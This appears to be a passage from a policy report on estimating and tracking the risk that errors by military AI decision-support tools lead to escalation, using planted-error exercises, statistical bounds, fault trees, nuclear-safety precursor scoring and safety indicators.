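
A closer test would plant known errors in the material analysts receive during a headquarters exercise and count how many each barrier catches. Airport security similarly uses software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them.

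The exercise staff would first prepare chatbot answers with errors such as a cargo that no source mentions, an outdated target record, or a missing caveat. They would mix these with true answers that look just as alarming. Without the true answers, a team could get a perfect score by rejecting everything, which in a real crisis would mean ignoring genuine warnings.

Analysts would then do their usual work, and their reports would go to reviewers and commanders. Observers would record where each error stopped. With 200 planted errors, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

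| Barrier | Errors that reached it | Errors caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's own check | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Reviewer | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Commander's request for a second source | 56 | 14 | 25% |
| Final check before forces move | 42 | 21 | 50% |

In this example, 21 errors, or about one in ten, would get past every check and cause forces to move. The catch rates for each check are more useful than the total because they help planners decide which check to strengthen and can be used in a probability model of escalation.

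Catch rates for the later stages would be less precise because fewer errors reach them. With 42 errors, the margin of error on a 50 per cent catch rate is about 15 percentage points either way. Exercise staff could reduce this margin by inserting extra errors directly at the later stages.

The reviewers' rate in the table may be low because the errors that analysts miss are the hardest to spot, or because reviewers relax when an analyst has already approved the report. To find out which, the staff could give the same flawed report to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and tell only one group that an analyst had approved it. If that group caught fewer errors, trust in the analyst would be the cause.

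A comparison group should do the same work without AI, using source documents that contain the same traps. Without this group, researchers could mistake the effects of tired staff or a badly designed report form for effects of the AI. As in the aircraft experiments, some participants could also receive the same false claims labelled as a human colleague's work, which would show whether people check AI output less carefully than a colleague's.

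The main weakness is that participants in an exercise expect tricks. Planted errors would also have to be fairly common to produce enough data. If one answer in 20 were false, 200 errors would require 4,000 answers, or 100 for each of 40 analysts. In daily use, serious errors may be much rarer, and people may stop looking for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The exercise would therefore probably overstate how many errors staff catch in ordinary work. Planting a few errors on unannounced dates over several months would give a more realistic figure but take longer.

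The false reports would also have to stay out of live systems, which NORAD's simulated attack data entered in November 1979. Exercise staff should use a separate network, give each false report a hidden identifier and account for all of them before the exercise ends.

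## Estimating how often near misses happen and how often they escalate

An exercise with planted errors could show what share of errors each check catches. To estimate the danger in practice, a researcher also needs to know how many serious errors occur in a year and how often one leads to fighting. Neither number is public for military AI. The evidence is thin and puts only wide limits on both.

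### The rate and its parts

The yearly rate of escalation is the near-miss rate multiplied by the escalation probability:

E = N × q

Researchers see only the near misses that become public, so they have to estimate N from a smaller number:

N = R ÷ r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Escalations per year that begin with a decision support error |
| N | Near misses of a given kind per year, reported or not |
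| q | Escalation probability: the chance that a near miss of that kind would lead to conflict if it recurred |
| R | Near misses of that kind per year that become public |
| r | Reporting probability: the chance that a near miss becomes public |

If two events like the Chinese ship incident happened each year, and one in 1,000 led to conflict, E would be 0.002 escalations per year, or one every 500 years on average.

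N and q have to describe the same kind of event. False sentences in drafts are common and almost never dangerous. Armed forces rarely set out because of a false report, but the danger is much greater when they do. Multiplying the frequency of false sentences by the probability that a halted boarding escalates would therefore give a rate that is far too high. The examples below count only errors that caused forces to move.

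### One event in one year

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. Suppose one near miss became public in one year, and near misses occur independently at a constant average rate. The number of near misses in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, so if the average is μ per year, the chance of exactly k near misses in a year is e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!.

The exact 95 per cent interval leaves out rates that would make the observed count very surprising. At 0.025 events a year, the chance of seeing even one is 2.5 per cent, so that is the lower limit. At 5.57 a year, the chance of seeing one or none is 2.5 per cent, which gives the upper limit. Dividing by the reporting probability turns this into an interval for all near misses:

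| Assumed reporting probability | Simple estimate of near misses per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 to 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 to 55.7 |

A lower reporting probability raises both limits of the interval, but for any given probability the upper limit is about 220 times the lower one. If we know only that the reporting probability lies between 0.1 and 0.5, the range runs from 0.05 to 55.7 near misses a year, or from one in 20 years to more than one a week.

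### A window chosen after the event

The calculation also has a bias that the interval does not reflect, because nobody would have chosen 2026 as the window if CNN had not reported the ship incident that year.

If the true rate of public near misses is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, a researcher who estimates it only in years when a near miss makes the news will always count at least one. The average estimate will be 1.05 a year, more than ten times the true rate. The estimate also depends on the length of the window around the incident. One incident in a three-month window gives a rate of four a year, while one in a four-year window gives 0.25.

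A partial correction is to calculate the probability of a single event on the condition that at least one occurred, since the researcher would have ignored a year with none. This reduces the upper limit only slightly, from 5.57 to about 5.4, but the lower limit falls to zero, so a single event that prompted its own study cannot rule out even very low rates.

A better approach is to announce the window in advance, for example the calendar years 2027 and 2028, and leave the ship incident out of the count.

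### What zero escalations can show

If each near miss has an escalation probability of q, the chance that n independent near misses all end peacefully is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest value of q that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

upper bound on q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Near misses without escalation | Upper 95% bound on q |
|---|---|
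| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The ship incident alone is therefore compatible with almost any probability of escalation. Even ten near misses without fighting would be compatible with a probability of one in four.

The bound is also too low if the near misses are not independent. The false missile warnings of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 all came from one faulty chip. By 6 June officers had seen the same false display three days earlier, so the harmless outcome that day is weak evidence of how they would treat an unfamiliar one. The bound is 63 per cent if the three warnings are counted as independent trials, but 95 per cent if they are counted as one. Near misses that all occurred in calm periods are also weak evidence of how often near misses would escalate in a crisis.

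The definition of a near miss can also distort the bound on the escalation rate. An error that leads to fighting is recorded as an incident rather than a near miss, so a list of near misses will contain no escalations, however dangerous the errors are. The count has to include every error that reached the same step in the decision process, whether or not it led to fighting.

Multiplying the two upper limits would be a mistake. In the example above, 55.7 near misses a year times a 95 per cent escalation probability gives about 53 expected escalations a year, but with that many expected, at least one would almost certainly occur. If none occurred in the year, the count of zero alone puts the upper 95 per cent bound on E at 3.0. To combine uncertain quantities properly, researchers usually draw thousands of random values for each and examine the spread of results.

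### A fault tree for nuclear false alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the chance that the United States or Russia launches missiles because of a false warning. They call such a war inadvertent. It would count as accidental escalation if the test is whether a leader with correct information would have acted differently.

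They used a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works back through the events that could cause it. Where several conditions must all hold, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst adds their rates. Their main inputs were as follows:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US-Russia crises per year | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | The Cuban Missile Crisis as the one clear case in 50 years |
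| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The same crisis |
| False alarms per year | Drawn from seven yearly counts | NORAD's conference records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Nuclear terrorist attacks mistaken for a state's attack | Wide range | A survey of security experts, plus simple assumptions |
| Chance that leaders launch on a serious false alarm | Wide range | No known launches |

In a formula for alarms in a crisis, if officers need y minutes on average to settle an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unsettled at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With invented values, if officers need two minutes on average, the chance is 5 per cent when leaders have six minutes to decide and 37 per cent when they have two.

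Barrett and colleagues ran 10,000 random draws under two assumptions about calm periods:

| Could leaders launch on a false alarm in calm times? | Median yearly probability | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| No, only in a crisis | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

In the first case, crises account for roughly half the estimated risk, although the inputs imply that they take up less than one day a year on average.

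The weakest input is the chance that leaders launch. For failures that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, then updated on the number of times the failure could have occurred but did not. After n such occasions, this method gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2). They knew of only one false alarm serious enough for a leader to consider launching, in 1995, when Russian warning systems detected a Norwegian research rocket, so the average is one in three. That number comes mostly from the starting assumption, and they suggest that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here.

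Under this method, halving the assumed number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by less than half, because fewer past alarms also mean fewer examples of officers stopping one from escalating. A model of AI errors built in the same way would give a headquarters a higher estimated chance of escalation per error simply because its record was short.

To check their averages, Barrett and colleagues applied the zero-event formula to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, treating each year as a trial. This gave an upper bound of 8 per cent a year. Their averages fall below this bound, but so would almost any plausible figure.

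A fault tree suits decision support because the steps from error to conflict already form a tree. An exercise with planted errors could supply probabilities for the early branches, but analysts would still have to use judgement to estimate the later ones, such as whether a ship's crew resists and how its government responds.

### Scoring each event's chance of disaster

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns from near misses without treating them all alike. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it began to analyse reactor events as precursors, meaning events that could have been steps towards core damage. A review had recommended this in 1978, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

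Analysts screen every event report that nuclear plants must file and run the serious ones through a computer model of the plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines two scores. If an event such as a loss of outside power disrupted the plant, the score is the probability of core damage given that event and whatever else had failed. If safety equipment was unavailable but no such event occurred, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is one in a million or higher, and as a significant precursor if it is one in 1,000 or higher.

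Nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24. The program counted ten precursors that year, meaning events whose estimated chance of leading to core damage met its threshold. When a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power that July, analysts put that chance at four in a million. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, an operator closed the wrong valve while the parallel cooling train was out for maintenance, so neither train was available. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the event fell below the threshold.

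A plain count of near misses can mislead because a few events may carry most of the risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The risk from military near misses could easily be as uneven. In an invented record with 20 events each scored at a one in 100,000 probability of escalation and one scored at one in 500, the last carries 91 per cent of the risk. Adding up the scores and dividing by the number of years gives an estimate of E that accounts for these differences.

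The NRC also scores events when nobody was at fault. When a generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in 2023, the NRC could not attribute the failure to poor performance by the operator, but still counted it as a precursor for both reactors. An armed force that did the same could score the ship incident without first deciding whether to blame the chatbot or the analyst.

A reactor's score comes from a model built on years of data about how often pumps and generators fail. No comparable model exists for how Beijing responds to a boarding, so a military score would have to rely on expert judgment.

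### What experts can add

The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests how much experts would disagree. Carnegie held three workshops in 2024 on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts. Each workshop used four invented crises set in 2029, and every crisis began with 25 deaths.

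Participants estimated the chance of moving from each of six thresholds to the next. The thresholds were, in order, the initial crisis, 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on a US state. Participants could also add routes that skipped steps.

For one of the China crises, estimates of the probability of an eventual strike on a US state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. Some of that gap doesn't matter in practice, since one in ten billion and one in a thousand trillion both effectively mean "it won't happen". But large differences remained when the researchers excluded the extreme answers, and expertise did not explain those differences.

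Individual participants also seemed more confident in their estimates than in discussion, where most stressed how uncertain escalation is. Their estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would come about by the route each considered most likely, but they disagreed about which route that was, naming between five and eight for each crisis. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement, so anyone who scores military near misses should publish the individual estimates.

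The workshops agreed more about where to reduce the risk. The researchers calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in each step's probability would reduce the chance of a strike on a US state, and the rankings were fairly similar across workshops. Part of this similarity came from how the steps were arranged, because most routes to the final step pass through the late steps. A less obvious result was the value of preventing a nuclear alert early in a crisis, before many people have died.

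### Estimating missing events from overlapping lists

The reporting probability need not remain a guess. Ecologists who want to count fish in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they caught the first time. Researchers can do the same with two lists of events. If one list has A events, the other has B, and M appear on both, the estimated total is:

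total = A × B ÷ M

Suppose a command's safety office has 30 near misses on file, journalists have found 12, and six appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60. Together the lists contain 36 different events, so about 24 are missing from both. The estimate changes sharply with the overlap. It would be 120 with three shared events and 40 with nine.

This method, known as capture-recapture, assumes that appearing on one list does not make an event more likely to appear on the other. Public AI databases violate this assumption badly because they draw on the same news stories. If two databases each list the ship incident and nothing else, the formula gives a total of one, which implies that no near misses are missing. Dramatic events cause a similar error because they are more likely to reach every list. The method also leaves out errors that nobody notices, since they cannot appear on either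 list. Secrecy can prevent researchers from matching entries, as when one list leaves out the ship's name and the date.

A random audit would make a much better second list, because the selection of reports cannot depend on whether an analyst has already disclosed an error. Suppose auditors check AI-assisted reports against the sources and find 20 serious errors, four of which analysts had already disclosed. The audit would then provide evidence that the reporting probability is about 20 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval would still be wide, at roughly 6 to 44 per cent.

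### Tools that change every few months

All of these methods use past events to describe present risk, which works better for reactors than for chatbots. Even Barrett and colleagues had to assume that false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied 30 years later. With AI tools, several assumptions fail much sooner:

- **A constant rate.** With frequent updates and fast-growing use, a yearly count may mix several error rates and very different amounts of work.
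- **Independent events.** An update can give the same flaw to every headquarters on the same day. Errors then arrive in bursts, and the Poisson interval is too narrow.
- **Stable barriers.** Catch rates measured with an old version may be too high for a more reliable one that people check less.
- **A stable reporting probability.** After a story like CNN's, staff may report more errors or fewer.

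Collecting enough data on each version would take too long. If a version runs for three months without a near miss, the upper 95 per cent bound on its near-miss rate is still 12 a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year would take three years without a near miss, and by then the version would probably be out of service.

Counting errors per use is quicker, and reviewers can do it before anyone relies on the tool. If they check 3,000 answers from a new version and find no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.1 per cent. This bound applies only to questions like the ones they tested. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) recommends combining limited data with expert opinion and evidence from similar systems, and revising the estimate as adversaries and technology change. An armed force could therefore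 start from the old version's record, but it should give that record less weight after each update.

### Whether the estimates are worth making

Critics can fairly say that these calculations make guesses look scientific. An official could cite the 0.025 from the worked example and a campaigner the 55.7, though both figures are based on the same single event. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "unclear" because the analysis would be so uncertain. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways such a war could start but does not calculate an overall probability. Adversaries also adapt, which can make past error rates a poor guide. For example, a state that learns how a rival's chatbot misreads manifests could plant documents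 to exploit the flaw.

A rough estimate can be enough. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the method can estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened and reveal ways they could happen that people might otherwise miss. He accepts that applying this engineering method to nuclear deterrence is hard. He aims only to estimate the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war to the right order of magnitude, or to a range of a few orders if necessary.

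Rough estimates are most useful for comparing measures. If a rule requiring officials to open the source document stops half of the false reports that would send out forces, it halves that part of the risk whether the starting rate is one in ten years or one in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues found that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year. Keeping both countries' forces at lowered alert half the time would reduce it only to 0.005. These comparisons depend on the model's structure, but they are much less sensitive to its most doubtful inputs than the total is.

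A range can also be enough to decide whether a measure is worth its cost. For example, a checking rule that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a clash that would cost $10 billion would pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a clash were above one in 5,000. Officials would then have to judge only whether the risk is above that level, and many of them could agree on this while disagreeing about the exact number.

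Policymakers would still use estimates of escalation risk if researchers refused to produce them. According to Bob Woodward's account, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The assessment reportedly helped prompt a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Publishing an estimate with its assumptions at least allows others to correct it.

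Critics of these estimates are right that present evidence doesn't support quoting a yearly probability of war caused by a chatbot. But defenders have the better argument for using the estimates to choose between checks.

### The count that would narrow the range most

The most useful new data would be a complete count of the AI errors that got into one command's distributed reports over a year chosen in advance, with the furthest step each error reached. The command would need to find the errors by auditing a large random sample of reports, not through voluntary reporting alone, because the probability that someone reports an error is unknown. It should also record how many AI-assisted reports it produced.

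Such a count would replace the weakest part of the calculation. With one public event and a reporting probability between 0.1 and 0.5, the top of the range is about 1,100 times the bottom. If a command checked all its reports and found ten errors, the 95 per cent interval would be 4.8 to 18.4, with the top less than four times the bottom. The two ranges describe different steps in the chain, but records of the furthest step each error reached would connect them. If 40 errors reached distributed reports, and eight of those led to orders and two to force movements, one distributed error in 20 would have got as far as the ship incident did.

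The escalation probability might remain the most uncertain term, since even a thorough audit may find no case that reached contact. More expert forecasts would probably not settle it, because the Carnegie participants disagreed so widely. Testing the chatbot alone would show how often it invents a cargo, but not how often a commander acts on that false information.

Special Operations Command would be a poor choice for the first count if the year being counted included spring 2026, because the total would certainly include the event that prompted the study.

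## Indicators for tracking the risk

An audit of that kind gives a good figure for one command in one year. Between audits, an armed force needs indicators, which are quantities it tracks over time because it expects them to move with the risk. Much of the useful thinking about indicators comes from chemical plants, which have the same problem because their worst accidents are too rare to count at any one site.

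### Lagging and leading indicators

A lagging indicator counts events that have happened, such as false reports that a headquarters had to withdraw. A leading indicator measures a condition that people expect to precede those events, such as the share of reports that nobody checked.

*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends one leading and one lagging indicator for every important safety control. If the control is a rule that analysts must open the source document before releasing a report, the leading indicator would be the share of reports for which they did so. The lagging indicator would be the number of released reports that the source turned out to contradict.

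Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, showed that even this guide does not consistently separate leading from lagging indicators. Under its formal definition, an alarm that fails a routine test is a leading indicator, but one of the guide's own examples lists the same failure as lagging. Hopkins thinks the labels matter less than how often the event occurs. In his view, managers should count an event that is frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. If years pass without one, they should instead count the nearest earlier event in the chain of causes that is frequent enough.

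The right indicator depends on the size of the organisation. A single headquarters may never send out aircraft on a false report, so it would have to count withdrawn reports instead. The Pentagon as a whole might have enough aborted operations to count those directly.

### Valid, countable and hard to game

An indicator is valid if it rises and falls with the risk that matters. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery did not, but the refinery also counted leaks and spills, which Hopkins notes rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, the year before the explosion. Managers' bonuses gave them little reason to respond, because the bonuses depended mainly on costs and measured safety largely by injuries. A valid indicator therefore helps only if someone has to act on it.

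Events that are to be counted need strict definitions. The inquiry after the explosion listed nine kinds of event that the company should count as a fire, including soot inside a distillation tower, and excluded fires in office rubbish bins. "Withdrawn report" needs an equally strict definition, or one command will count reports withdrawn over a misspelt name and another will count only those withdrawn over an invented cargo.

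Measures of activity are the easiest to game. A manager can in good conscience train more people by shortening the course, but understating equipment failures takes some dishonesty. Hopkins therefore prefers to count failures. This advantage is weaker for intelligence reports because a false report, unlike a broken pump, stays in use until someone decides to withdraw it.

### Published proposals

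Proposals for military AI mostly describe practices that would generate data, but do not specify how to calculate indicators from it. CSET recommends that units using decision support systems regularly renew a certification and share performance metrics with data scientists and testers. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a commission launched by the Dutch government, argues that states have a duty to test the performance, reliability and legal compliance of their systems. The policy brief *Trust by Design?* recommends voluntary reporting on military AI and assessments of whether a system preserves human control.

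*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports on five regional meetings in which officials and other specialists chose among ten safeguards for AI systems that a fictional state had two months to buy. For decision support, regular legal reviews, access to information from before deployment and consistent reliability drew high vote shares across regions. Independent outside review drew few votes for any system, partly because participants worried about confidentiality. This lack of support is a problem because audits are the best check on whether other indicators are reported accurately.

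Three other works are relevant to choosing indicators, though none proposes any of those below. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists risks of military decision support, including less cross-checking and pressure to shorten complex judgements. *Process Safety Metrics*, a chemical-industry guide from CCPS, counts challenges to protective layers as near misses and gives near misses their own tier. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes how diplomatic talks on military AI broadened in 2025, but a count of talks would measure government activity, not how often systems fail.

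### Nine candidates

All the formulas below are inferred. The last column distinguishes practices proposed in a named work from indicators based on the cases or on a risk someone has identified.

| Indicator | Formula | Data holder | Main weakness | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports withdrawn (lagging) | AI-assisted reports withdrawn for factual error ÷ AI-assisted reports issued × 1,000 | Issuing command | Units can leave errors uncorrected | Inferred: Chinese ship |
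| Reports labelled (leading) | AI-assisted reports carrying a label ÷ all reports that logs show AI helped write | Platform operator, issuing command | A standard footer on everything scores 100% | Inferred: Chinese ship |
| Sources checked (leading) | AI-assisted reports checked against the original source ÷ AI-assisted reports issued | Issuing command | Opening a document is not reading it | Inferred; risk named by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
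| Advice rejected (leading) | Recommendations rejected or changed ÷ recommendations shown | Software operator | A low rate can mean good advice or blind trust | Inferred; over-reliance named by GC REAIM |
| Decision time (leading) | Median time from recommendation to decision | Software operator | An idle screen looks like careful thought | Inferred: Lavender |
| Barriers left (lagging) | Number of checks remaining when someone caught the error | Investigating office | Adding a useless check improves the score | Inferred: Chinese ship |
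| Use before testing (leading) | Operational uses before tests are complete ÷ all operational uses | Platform operator, test office | Testers can shorten the tests | Testing proposed by GC REAIM |
| Reporting delay (lagging) | Median days from event to report | Office receiving reports | Omits events nobody reports | Inferred: Chinese ship |
| Certification in date (leading) | Units with current certification ÷ units using the system | Service headquarters | Units can take an easier test | Certification proposed by CSET |

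**Withdrawals** need to be counted over a fixed period after each report is issued, which could be 90 days. False claims may take months to surface, so this month's withdrawals may involve reports issued much earlier. Dividing them by the number of reports issued this month understates the withdrawal rate when output is growing.

**Source checks** address the failure in the ship case, where the analyst's claim did not match the cargo. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may skip such checks because they believe the software "already cross-checks everything". At Minab, however, the database was out of date, so a check against it might have shown a perfect match. The record should therefore include the age of the source.

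**Rejection rates** mean little until someone establishes which recommendations were wrong. Suppose software gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An attentive officer who rejects those 50 has the same 5 per cent rejection rate as a careless one who rejects 50 at random and catches about two or three of the errors.

**Decision time** is similarly ambiguous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count faster decisions among the benefits of these systems, so the office that bought the software could present a drop in decision time as a success. A minimum decision time makes sense for a strike on a fixed building, but not for a crew facing an incoming missile.

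**Barriers left** would be more informative if weighted by how well each check works. Two remaining independent checks that each catch half of errors let one error in four through, while three that each catch a tenth let through nearly three in four.

The **use before testing** indicator conflicts with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's recommendation to deploy new tools to command centres during real operations so that engineers get feedback. Counting only uses in which someone acted on the output would reduce this conflict. The indicator should also cover tested tools used for untested tasks, since Probasco and colleagues expect users to apply general-purpose systems in ways developers have not validated.

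**Reporting delay** is more useful when split into the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to report. Slow discovery suggests weak checks, while slow reporting after discovery suggests that people are reluctant to report or that the form is hard to use.

### When the count and the rate disagree

Suppose reported errors double in a year while use triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
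|---|---|---|---|
| Reported errors | 20 | 40 | Doubled |
| AI-assisted reports issued | 10,000 | 30,000 | Tripled |
| Reported errors per 1,000 reports | 2.0 | 1.3 | Down by a third |

The number of errors rose, but the error rate fell because use grew faster than errors did. If reporting habits stayed the same, each of the tool's reports became more reliable, but commanders received twice as many false ones. The expected number of escalations depends on that total, so it would have doubled if each error was as likely to cause escalation as before. An official who cited only the rate would describe the tool's reliability correctly but give a misleading picture of the risk.

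With numbers this small, the improvement might also be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the second year's rate runs from about 0.4 to 1.1 times the first year's.

### Why users are a poor measure of exposure

In May 2026 the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users of its GenAI.mil platform and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user since December. The average doesn't distinguish between someone who tried the chatbot once and an analyst who uses it all day.

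Sources also differ in what they mean by "user". In February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as used by 3 million personnel, which is roughly the entire workforce. At about the same time, DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported just over a million unique users. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that 1.5 million people were using it, and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* called them daily users. Daily use on that scale is hard to reconcile with 57 million prompts in more than five months, since 1.3 million people entering one prompt a day would pass that total in about six weeks.

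Fortune (2026) reported 1.7 million users by September, up 31 per cent from May. If errors had doubled and prompts had tripled over the same months, errors per user would have risen by about half, while errors per prompt would have fallen by a third.

Prompts are a better denominator, but many of them concern job descriptions and contracts rather than military operations. User counts can understate exposure because a few users can do a lot of operational work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. The best denominator is the number of products that commanders rely on, such as intelligence reports issued or targets processed.

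### More errors or better reporting

A rise in reports can mean more errors or better reporting, and a random audit can show which. The reported figures in the worked example fit at least three situations:

| Errors per 1,000 reports found by audit | Share of errors reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, then 10 | 20%, then 13% | Staff reported a smaller share |
| 10, then 6.7 | 20%, then 20% | The reports became more accurate |
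| 10, then 3.3 | 20%, then 40% | Accuracy and reporting both improved |

The audit has to be large. If auditors check 3,000 reports and find 30 errors, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate is about 7 to 14 per 1,000, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish the first two situations. At 20 minutes a report, that audit would take 1,000 hours.

Planted errors measure reporting more directly, because the exercise staff know how many there are. If analysts catch 30 and report 12, they report 40 per cent of what they notice. If they catch 30 the next year and report 24, their willingness to report has doubled, so reports of real errors could double over the same period without any increase in the errors themselves. As with catch rates, tests on unannounced dates would give a more realistic figure.

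Militaries should not reward commanders for low report counts. Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the risk. Withholding reports is a harder way to improve an audited error rate than a report count.

### What an armed force could publish

A service could publish yearly service-wide figures on withdrawals per thousand reports, labelling, source checks, certification, use before testing and reporting delays without revealing much about its operations. The figures should not name systems or commands. The House draft already calls for unclassified yearly counts of incidents, and if it also required data on the amount of use, readers could calculate incident rates.

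Rejection rates and decision times for a particular system should stay secret. A state that wanted to plant false documents would benefit from knowing that officers at one headquarters accept nearly all of a tool's advice within a minute. Details of the barriers that remained in a near miss would likewise show an adversary which checks are weak. Even a count published without details can reveal an incident if the number is very small, because a country that saw aircraft turn back could match the event to the entry. Combining counts from several years would reduce that risk.

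Outsiders would still need a reason to believe the figures. Participants in UNIDIR's meetings suggested that vetted reviewers, other government bodies or parliamentary committees could provide outside review while preserving secrecy. Any of these could check the calculations without releasing the underlying reports.

The amount of use is the easiest indicator to start with. The Pentagon has already published its total number of prompts, so it evidently does not consider overall use secret. A yearly total of AI-assisted intelligence reports, rounded to the nearest ten thousand, would be far more useful than the prompt total for calculating an error rate.
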